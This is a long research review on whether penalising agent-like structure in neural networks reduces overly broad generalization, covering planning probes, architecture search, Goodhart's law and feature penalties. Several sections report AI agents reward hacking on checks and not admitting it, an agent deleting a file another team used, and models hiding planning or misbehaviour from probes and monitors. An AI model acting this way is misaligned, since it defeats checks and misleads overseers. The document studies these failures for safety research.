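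The plans and the benefit from extra time also appeared together in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for 50 million steps, and found that extra time helped reliably only once the probes could read the plans well. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps. The benefit then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer needed the extra time for them.

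Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm from the parameters. Some of the DRC's memory channels each stand for a direction of movement, and a high value at a square means a box or the agent will move that way from there. Learned filters extend a route by one square in the channel's direction, which amounts to a partial model of what each move does. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the filters carry back along the route, erasing it so that another route can take over. When two routes compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

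When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

They conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. It has a transition model, a process that compares routes, and values that determine which route it picks. Those values differ slightly from the training reward, which includes a small cost for every step, because the route channels do not represent the length of a route. The network usually picks the shorter route anyway because its two ends meet sooner. This mismatch between the learned goal representation and the objective is harmless here.

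Two results from Taufeeque and colleagues matter for penalties. The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they strengthened the route-extending filters by a factor of 1.4, so its algorithm was more general than its ordinary performance suggested. They also found that using probes for the agent's movement to change its next action worked in only 20.7% of attempts, while changing the route channels directly worked in 53.2%. The probes put some weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan. A penalty based on such a probe would partly suppress activity that has nothing to do with planning.

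### Look-ahead in a chess network

The DRC has memory and repeats its computation, so a network with neither might not learn to look ahead. One test is Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, which normally combines a network that suggests moves with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network has 15 layers, receives only the current position as input and chooses a move in a single pass, yet it plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

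Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, to find positions where simple rules of thumb probably fail. The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, and copied the resulting activations for one square into the network's processing of the original position. Replacing the tenth-layer activations for the square where the player would move a piece after the opponent's reply typically lowered the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares was much smaller.

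They also found a component that carries information from that later square back to the square of the first move. Setting one of its connections to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had a large effect in more than 10% of puzzles. A simple probe predicted the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters.

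So a network with fixed depth and no memory can learn at least limited look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot between positions.

Leela's built-in tree search did not prevent the network from learning to look ahead either. Training may even have encouraged look-ahead, because the network learned to reproduce the moves a tree search had selected. Hubinger and colleagues said only that built-in search might reduce the benefit of learning to search, so this result doesn't refute them. A fair test would compare Leela with the same network trained without the tree search.

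### Search or many rules of thumb

The rival explanation is that these networks contain a very large number of rules of thumb. A chess network could learn to use the arrangement of the pieces alone to favour a knight move that attacks two pieces at once, without calculating the moves that follow.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello with over 99% accuracy by updating an internal picture of the board and then using it to find the moves. Researchers can read and edit this world model, but many of the network's neurons act as narrow rules about particular squares, and the network may well build the model from a collection of separate rules. Finding a world model in a network is therefore little evidence that the network uses search.

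Interventions are better evidence. If a network looks ahead, changing its representation of a later move should change its current choice, and this happens in both the Sokoban network (DRC) and the chess network (Leela). A network that searches should also compare alternatives, as the DRC does through suppression between routes. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in Leela and did not test for comparison, but Cruz later found evidence that Leela considers several lines.

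In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a newer Leela network evaluates candidate moves through largely separate internal features. Of the 100 features that most affected each of its top two moves, about 13 were the same for both. This fits a search that examines several moves in parallel, but separate sets of rules that each score one move would produce the same pattern.

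Another test uses positions far from the training data, where a general search should still work and rules of thumb should fail. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess network with no external search and removed every position with an unusual set of pieces, such as three white queens, from its training data. The network completely solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of puzzles with unusual sets of pieces. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 13.8% were among the ten best according to the chess engine Stockfish. Such boards may have many more than ten good moves, so this score may understate how well the network played. Even so, its ability to choose good moves seems to have carried over much less well than its ability to choose legal ones.

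Even a network that looks ahead sometimes follows rules of thumb instead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its processing stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, almost half of which ended in checkmate, the network found the right move at an intermediate layer but played a different one. Its look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the last layers favoured safe, quiet moves over sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations against this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

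Leela has a working look-ahead mechanism but fails to act on it in thousands of positions. This weakens the argument in *Behavior versus structure* that agent-like structure guarantees agent-like behaviour on untested inputs. To predict a network's behaviour from its structure, researchers need to know about everything that affects its output, not just whether it contains a planner.

### Written reasoning as extra depth

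Language models can get around limits on depth. Most are transformers, in which each layer can use only results from the layers below it. A result computed in the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model outputs it as a word and takes that word as input on the next pass.

Suppose each layer of a 15-layer network can follow one step of a plan. The network can then follow at most 15 steps in a single pass. If it writes down its progress after each pass, it can continue from there, so ten passes can cover 150 steps.

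A limit on layers therefore restricts a language model's planning only if the developer also restricts how much the model can write, which would reduce its performance on many ordinary tasks. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that because people plan, a network that learns to predict them may develop machinery for reasoning about plans, and could reuse it for plans of its own. Limits on the architecture don't remove this source of planning from a model trained on human text.

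### How DARTS selects a design

Architecture search automates the choice of network design, and developers could use it to look for designs that perform well without agent-like structure. The failures of Differentiable Architecture Search (DARTS), a well-studied method, show what can go wrong. DARTS designs a small unit called a cell, which developers stack many times to form the full network. The cell consists of points joined by connections, and DARTS chooses one operation for each connection.

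The candidate operations include convolutions, which apply learned filters, and pooling, which summarises neighbouring values. A third candidate is the skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged and has nothing to learn. Testing every combination would take far too long, so DARTS uses all the candidates at once and gives each a weight:

output = Σ wₖ × oₖ(input), where wₖ = exp(αₖ) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ)

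Here oₖ is a candidate operation and αₖ is an adjustable number that determines its weight. The weights on each connection add up to 1. Gradient descent alternates between improving the ordinary parameters on training data and improving the α values on separate validation data. As *DARTS+* (2019) explains, DARTS then keeps only the operation with the largest weight on each connection and only the two strongest incoming connections at each point.

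This works only if an operation's weight reflects how useful it will be in the final network, and often it doesn't. If the search runs too long, skip connections dominate the cell and the finished network performs badly. *DARTS+* described this "collapse" in 2019, and *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) lists a 2020 study by Zela and colleagues among others that found it.

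*Fair DARTS* (2019) explains why the weights can be misleading. During the search, DARTS adds the output of a skip connection to that of a convolution. This combination is easy to train, and the skip connection's weight grows much faster than the others. Since the weights must add up to 1, the convolution's weight shrinks. At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the skip connection and discards the convolution that made it useful. Suppose the pair has an error of 5%, the convolution alone 6% and the skip connection alone 12%. If the skip connection has a weight of 0.6, DARTS selects it even though it has the highest error of the three.

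*DARTS-* (2020) adds that a skip connection has two roles in the search. It helps gradients reach the early layers of the large temporary network, and it is a candidate for the final one. Its weight reflects its usefulness in both roles, though only the second should affect whether it is chosen. *Single-DARTS* (2021) argues that the drift towards operations without learnable parameters is also irreversible.

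Collapse is now largely of historical interest because researchers have found many ways to reduce it. The survey *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023) describes several. *DARTS+* stops the search early when it sees warning signs, such as two or more skip connections in a cell. P-DARTS randomly blocks skip connections, less often as the search goes on. *DARTS-* adds a separate skip connection to help with training and gradually removes it, so that the candidate skip connection's weight no longer reflects both its usefulness in the final network and its help with training. A variant called R-DARTS raised accuracy on a standard image dataset by up to 3.64 percentage points.

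Newer design searches can work on whole programs, but a part's value still depends on the parts around it. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), language models evolved programs that evaluate positions in board games. One program for Othello switched abruptly to counting discs when ten squares were left empty. When it was combined with a deep search that looked past this point, its evaluations became misleading and it chose worse moves late in the game.

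### Searching for less agent-like designs

A search for less agent-like designs would have to score each design, but the design alone does not determine what a network learns. The DRC's architecture did not change during training, yet its plans became readable only after many training steps. Developers would therefore have to train and inspect each candidate, which is slow. DARTS saves time by testing all the parts together in one temporary network, but this also makes its scores inaccurate. A planning process might likewise depend on several parts together, so that no single part gets a high score.

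A simpler option is to penalise features that seem to favour search, such as memory. For the Sokoban networks, suppose the task loss is the share of levels a network fails to solve, and the structure score, weighted by λ, is 1 for a network with memory and 0 for one without. The DRC, which has memory, has a total loss of 0.01 + λ, and the ResNet, which has none, has a total loss of 0.04. Any λ above 0.03 therefore selects the ResNet, which still solves 96% of levels. But Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, so penalising memory would not necessarily remove planning.

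Scores based on probes have a different bias. Researchers found plans in the DRC and Leela partly because both networks keep information about each square at a matching place in their activations. A design that scattered the same information would be harder to probe and so would score lower. A search over designs could therefore favour networks that are hard to read, even if they planned just as much as the others.

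Developers may not be able to fix a misleading structure score the way researchers repaired DARTS. P-DARTS successfully penalises skip connections, but a program can recognise those with certainty because they are on the list of candidate operations, and planners are not on any such list. Researchers also noticed the collapse of DARTS because the finished networks were less accurate. A disguised planner would stay accurate, so developers would get no such warning unless they also ran out-of-domain tests, for example on Sokoban levels with more boxes.

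## When a trained proxy comes apart from its target

Premise 2 of the objection is that a structural penalty acts on a measure of agent-like structure, not on breadth itself. That measure is a proxy, which developers optimize or check in place of what matters. People often confuse two ways that proxies fail. Under Goodhart's law, optimizing a score eventually stops it from tracking what it stood for. In goal misgeneralization, the score is correct, but the model learns a different goal that was consistent with the score throughout training.

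A developer can tell whether a model is exploiting a faulty reward or pursuing a misgeneralized goal by checking the reward it earns when it misbehaves. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) explains that the reward stays high in the first case but is low in the second, because in the new situation the model is pursuing something other than what is rewarded.

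### How a correlation breaks under selection

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways this happens. Garrabrant's earlier essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates them with basketball examples.

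Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy is a noisy measure of its target, so picking the top scorer selects partly for noise. For example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer probably plays worse than the best player, who may be much shorter.

Suppose a developer trains 100 models and keeps the one with the lowest structure score. The models' breadth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the score equals breadth plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. On average, the chosen model's score is 3.5 points below the mean, but its breadth is only 1.8 below, compared with 2.5 below for the narrowest of the 100 models. If the error is twice as large, the chosen model's score is 5.6 points below the mean and its breadth is only 1.1 below. The score overstates the improvement in breadth, but the lowest-scoring model is still the best choice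 available.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the target over the ordinary range but not outside it. Height usually predicts basketball ability, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. A structure score has the same weakness if researchers validate it on ordinary networks and then use it in training that produces unusual ones. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than the regressional type, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

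Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a measure without changing what it indicated. For example, basketball skill is correlated with height, but practising basketball does not make a person taller. Likewise, a penalty on one layer might remove the map that Arghal and colleagues could read there without changing how the model navigates. Garrabrant notes that this problem does not arise when people only choose among existing candidates. A developer can therefore avoid it by using the score to select among finished models instead of adding it to the loss.

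The last type, adversarial Goodhart, needs a second agent that exploits the measure, like a player who lies about their height. For a structure score, the second agent would be a model that knew about the score and had a reason to lower it.

Noise becomes a much bigger problem when the errors are related to the goal. Call the drop in a model's structure score M and the real narrowing G, so that M is G plus an error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that when G and the error both follow bell curves and M is large, each extra point of M brings about

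(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of G. Here a is the variance of G, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative if large errors tend to come with small values of G. They assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the result positive. But a structure score could easily have more error than signal. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = 0, each point of M still brings 0.2 points of narrowing. With c = −1 it brings none, and with c = −1.5 it brings −0.25, so harder selection produces broader models.

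Disguised planners would push c in this direction, because they have a large error but little or no narrowing. A low score becomes less informative as such models become more common among the candidates.

The frequency of very large errors matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the law is more likely to hold when errors have long tails, meaning that extreme values are unusually common. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which the largest errors occur with the smallest goal values. With one choice of settings, the average goal value is 1 across all candidates but only about 0.001 among those that score above 30 on the proxy.

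### Over-optimized reward models

The best measurements of Goodhart's law in language models come from reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers then train a language model to get high scores from the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far this training can go before the answers get worse.

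Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the experiments used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on its labels. The experiments then optimized answers for a proxy's score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself is trained to produce answers that score higher.

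As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. The gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the first formula. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. By d = 5, all of the improvement has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

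Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score if the errors were normally distributed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy will also give high scores to answers that are far too long. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score fell off less as optimisation increased. A KL penalty acted only like stopping training early and didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the original model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

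Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning formula for this curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

More recent work has connected the limit to the evidence behind the proxy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They prove that the possible improvement grows roughly as

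√min(log M, K)

where M is now the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more optimization can't help, and it may do harm. Extra data helps very slowly. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. In the experiments, the best gold score followed this pattern closely, though the preferences came from a model and not from people.

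Developers should therefore optimise a proxy only as hard as the evidence for it justifies. This is a problem for structure scores because the evidence for them is hard to collect. Comparisons between two answers are easy to collect, but showing that a structure score tracks breadth requires training whole networks, scoring them and then testing them out of domain. Developers will have far fewer than 300,000 such networks, and gradient descent puts a lot of optimisation pressure on the score.

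Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still produces useful results. This gives supporters of structural penalties a reason to want less capable systems, provided the penalty really reduces capability.

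### How often current agents cheat

When an AI agent passes an automated check without doing the task, the check has failed as a proxy for the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. The start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It measures reward hacking as the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash as 62.8%. It also describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

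Differences this large suggest that developers can do a lot to keep a model's behaviour close to what a check is meant to measure. But low rates on one benchmark don't guarantee low rates elsewhere. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked.

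Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked 1,518 records of 22 models working on cybersecurity problems. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Strict instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under stricter instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted towards a different method. The study tested instructions, not training, but critics expect the same pattern from a structural penalty. They expect the behaviour the developer named to drop sharply and be partly replaced by another that serves the same purpose.

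Cheating can also carry over to new tasks. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 70% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. The agents picked up the habit from their context without any training, but it still spread to a task where nobody wanted it.

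### A correct score and the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues studied the other kind of failure using simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, so the reward matches what the designers want. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere.

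The agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to move right, which had earned the same reward as going to the coin throughout training.

The network has a policy, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimate was highest next to the end wall, and a coin made no noticeable difference to it. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the policy had shared the critic's goal, the agent would have stopped at the wall, but it walked straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

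Someone who looked for the agent's goal in the critic would have found "reach the wall", which is neither what the designers wanted nor what the agent did. Penalising that representation might have had little effect on where the trained agent went, and any penalty on a represented goal could have the same problem.

Two maze experiments gave similar results. In one, a mouse agent was trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In the other, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. Hubinger and colleagues had described a similar hypothetical case involving red doors.

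An agent can also learn to value a useful step too much. In a fourth game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

Greater variety in training largely solved the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was also enough. The maze agent needed more variety, and kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area. A later agent in *CoinRun* (2023) learned to go for the coin after further training on the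 test levels, where it received no information about reward.

### What counts as too broad

In these experiments, the agents' abilities generalized about as far as the designers wanted, but their goals were wrong. A penalty that weakened the CoinRun agent's ability to handle new levels would have made it worse at the game without teaching it to go for the coin. Placing a few coins at random corrected the goal and left the ability intact. The two forms of overly broad generalization therefore need different remedies.

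A measure of agent-like behaviour doesn't separate good goals from bad ones either. Langosco and colleagues generated paths across a 20 by 20 grid and tested whether each was better explained by a walker trying to reach some square or by one following fixed reactions to its surroundings. The method gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent both to a walker heading for the right square and to one heading for the wrong square. It gave 7% to a walker that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The paths were artificial and the test is behavioural, but a structural measure would also fail to separate the right goal from the wrong one if the first two walkers planned their routes in the same way.

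Supporters of the penalty can reasonably reply that a misgeneralized goal is dangerous mainly because the system is good at pursuing it. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system that fails to generalize at all only risks accidents, while a capable one can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Reducing competence outside the training domain would therefore limit the damage from a bad goal, though it would limit the benefit from a good goal equally. Removing learned search would not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization, which can occur without it.

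### When a structure score should keep tracking breadth

The following conditions are inferences from work on other proxies, since none of these experiments optimized a structure score.

Weak pressure is safer than strong pressure. Choosing the lowest-scoring of 100 finished models applies about as much pressure as best-of-100 sampling, which is modest by the standards of Gao's experiments, and finished models can't adapt to the score. But this selection can't reduce breadth much, because the score tracks breadth only indirectly, through structure. If the score correlates at 0.7 with real structure, structure correlates at 0.7 with breadth, and the errors are independent, the score correlates with breadth at only about 0.5. The chosen model would then be about 1.2 standard deviations narrower than average, compared with 2.5 for the narrowest of the 100.

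The penalty is also likely to fail if the model can reduce it without becoming narrower or losing much performance, because gradient descent will tend to favour that solution. A developer can rarely rule this out in advance, as the trouble with skip connections in architecture search showed.

A score is also more reliable when it measures something that causes the behaviour. In the Sokoban network, directly changing the route channels altered the agent's next action far more often than probe-based changes did. A penalty on the route channels would therefore affect the planning itself, at least at first. With further training, the network might re-encode its plans elsewhere, and the score would then no longer measure what causes the behaviour.

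Retraining the score on the current network should help with this. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that training a fresh reward model at each of k stages raises the final gold score by βd log k. This reduces the damage from extremal Goodhart but not from ordinary noise.

The score is most likely to fail when a developer trains a probe once, on ordinary networks, and then applies strong gradient pressure against it. Researchers have found that training against a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can make misbehaviour less visible without removing it.

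Goal misgeneralization is still a risk even if the score is accurate. The penalty applies only to training inputs, so a network could learn to avoid planning on those inputs and still plan on others. In training, it would look the same as a network that never plans, just as going to the coin and going right looked the same in CoinRun. The CoinRun experiments suggest that it might help to calculate the penalty on some inputs from outside the training domain, even if they are only a small share.

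Developers also need a second measure that they don't optimize. Garrabrant recommends using one proxy to choose an option and another, with independent errors, to estimate the real result. For a structural penalty, the second measure would be a direct test of out-of-domain behaviour. The developer would have to keep this test out of training and model selection, much as Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. If the structure score falls and the behavioural test doesn't improve, the penalty is no longer reducing overly broad generalization.

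## Penalising specific internal features

Penalising an internal feature can suppress the behaviour that depends on it, or training can produce the same behaviour in another way. If the objection is right, the second will happen, because training still rewards competence (premise 3) and equally competent alternatives exist (premise 4). Researchers have tested these premises most directly by penalising features that represent photo backgrounds or character traits.

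### One carrier or two

Suppose a model's output is a single parameter w, and the task loss is lowest when w equals 1. With a penalty on w, the total loss is

L = (w − 1)² + λw²

which is lowest at w = 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 9, w falls to 0.1, so the penalty suppresses nine-tenths of the function. The function has only one carrier, meaning one internal quantity that produces it, so the model can't reduce the penalty without doing the task worse.

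Now suppose that two parameters add up to the output, and the penalty applies to only one of them:

L = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + λw₁²

For any λ above zero, this is lowest at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The penalty is then zero, but the output is still 1 because the function has moved to the carrier that the penalty doesn't cover. This is re-encoding, in which information moves to another direction, layer or format in response to a penalty on its original carrier.

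Re-encoding takes time. Suppose the model starts at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 with λ = 9, and gradient descent takes very small steps. The task error starts at zero, so w₂ initially has no gradient. The penalty quickly shrinks w₁, and the output drops to about 0.3. This creates a task error, which raises w₂ until the output is back at 1. A developer who stopped training at the low point would conclude that the penalty had worked.

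Penalising both parameters suppresses the function again, reducing the output to 2/(2 + λ), or 0.18 at λ = 9. So the penalty has to cover every parameter that training could use to carry the function.

The second carrier, w₂, could stand for either the disguised planner (model B) or the narrow rules of thumb (model C) from the earlier example. Experiments have produced both kinds of substitute.

### Removing gender from word embeddings

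An early example comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. Embeddings learned from ordinary text pick up gender stereotypes. Two well-known methods tried to remove these stereotypes using a gender direction, the difference between the lists for "he" and "she". One method edited finished embeddings so that words such as "nurse" had no component along this direction. The other changed the training loss to concentrate gender information in a single number, which users could discard.

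Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information each method left. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest original gender associations, trained a new classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. The classifier identified the original association for 88.9% of the words after the editing method and 96.5% after the change to the loss. Without either method, the figure was about 98%.

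The information survived because most words kept their positions relative to each other. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it could still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

This differs slightly from re-encoding, because the editing method involved no further training that could have moved the information. The embeddings already contained it in more than one form, as if w₂ had been above zero from the start.

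### A shortcut in bird photographs

With further training, a network can move information to where a penalty doesn't apply. Fel, Kowal and colleagues tracked this process in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), using a harmless case, an image classifier that tells land birds from water birds.

They combined pictures of birds with separate backgrounds. In the training set of 2,066 birds, every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water, so the network could predict the labels from either the bird or the background. The test set showed each of 256 new birds on both backgrounds. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. Without a penalty, it was 51.6%.

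To find a direction for the background, Fel and colleagues took 64 birds, showed each one on both backgrounds, and subtracted the network's average activations for land from those for water. This required no labels for the birds. They then penalised the network's reliance on that direction, meaning how much the background affects the answer. The simplest version of the penalty is

penalty = average of (∇s · v)²

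where v is the background direction and ∇s is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. Their product measures how much the score changes when the activations move slightly along v. Another version replaces an image's value along v with the value from a different image and measures the change in the score. With penalties of this kind on the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose to between 93% and 97.7%.

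This is a clear success for penalising an internal feature. The intended solution and the shortcut fit the labels equally well, and the penalty made the network generalize as the researchers wanted. It helped that the bird's appearance predicted the label as well as the background did, so the network had a good alternative. This corresponds to the case in the earlier example where model C can match the other models' task loss.

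Fel and colleagues also observed re-encoding. When they kept penalising the original direction, accuracy improved, but the network gradually came to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recalculating the direction every 50 training steps kept up with this movement and raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

How often to recalculate depends on how quickly the network re-encodes the background. In a simplified linear model, Fel and colleagues found that the new representation grows in proportion to the correlation between the remaining task error and the penalised concept. Similarly, in the two-parameter example, w₂ grows only while there is an error for it to correct. Each recalculation removes the network's latest encoding of the background, which can increase the error and restart the re-encoding. Re-encoding slows as the network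 learns to classify the birds without the background.

### Whether a new probe can find the concept

The bird experiments allow a test of the objection's conclusion that the resulting model is harder to recognise. Fel and colleagues compared the original probe with new probes trained on the finished network, scoring each from 0.5 (chance) to 1.0 (perfect).

The result depended on the penalty and the layer. Some penalties on the last layer, including the gradient version above, left the original probe's score near 1.0. The network still represented the background in the same place but had mostly stopped using it. The penalties with the highest accuracy reduced the original probe's score for the background to near chance, and a new, more powerful probe also failed to detect it. Fel and colleagues interpret this as erasure from that layer. Only the final classifier comes after the last layer,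 and it is less powerful than the new probe, so the network can make little use of information that the probe can't find.

A less obvious form of re-encoding appeared when LEACE, an existing erasure method, was applied to a middle layer. LEACE makes the average activations the same for both backgrounds, which leaves a linear probe with nothing to detect. The original probe scored 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

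For example, suppose two activations are each +1 or −1 equally often on both backgrounds, but they always match on land and always have opposite signs on water. Each activation averages zero on both backgrounds, so neither one identifies the background by itself. But their product is +1 on land and −1 on water. Later layers can compute this product, and a linear probe can then read the background from it.

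New linear probes recovered the concept in most of the settings that Fel and colleagues tested, which included both language models and image classifiers. This limits the objection, because although a penalty can hide information from the probe used in training, a new linear probe can usually still find it. Developers would need labelled examples of the concept to train the new probe, however. These are easy to produce for image backgrounds but would be much harder to produce for a planner in a language model.

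### Blocking features behind emergent misalignment

The closest existing test of a structural penalty against overly broad generalization is BLOCK-EM (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026), a method for preventing emergent misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer language model, on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They penalised a small number of internal features to try to make the model learn the bad financial advice without becoming misaligned on other subjects.

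They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The one they used has about 131,000 features for layer 20. They narrowed these down to 20 in several steps:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the bad advice without any penalty, so that it became broadly misaligned.
2. They ran this model and the original one on 44 test prompts, and kept the 250 features whose average activation had risen most and the 250 whose activation had fallen most.
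3. They tested each feature's effect on behaviour. They pushed the original model's activations along the feature to see whether it became misaligned, and pushed the misaligned model's activations the other way to see whether it improved.
4. They tested the best candidates at a range of strengths, rejected any strength that made more than 10% of answers incoherent, and chose the 20 features with the strongest effects.

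The behavioural tests were important for choosing which features to penalise. Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 features whose activations changed most, without testing their effects, reduced it only partially.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then fine-tuned the original model again with a one-sided penalty. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

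max(0, activation now − activation in the original model)²

and for a feature that falls with misalignment, the two activations change places. For example, if a feature of the rising kind has an activation of 0.5 in the original model, an increase to 0.8 costs 0.3² = 0.09, while a decrease to 0.2 costs nothing. Training is therefore free to change these features in the harmless direction and to change all other features in any way. When the researchers randomly swapped which features counted as rising and falling, the penalty worked much less well.

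Without the penalty, 40% of answers to a separate set of general test prompts were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. At λ = 1,000, the rate fell to 21%, with almost no incoherent answers. At λ = 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Incoherent answers cannot count as misaligned, which could explain at most 12 points of the 37-point reduction. The model also continued to give bad financial advice at close to the usual rate across a wide range of λ, so the penalty did much more than slow the model's learning.

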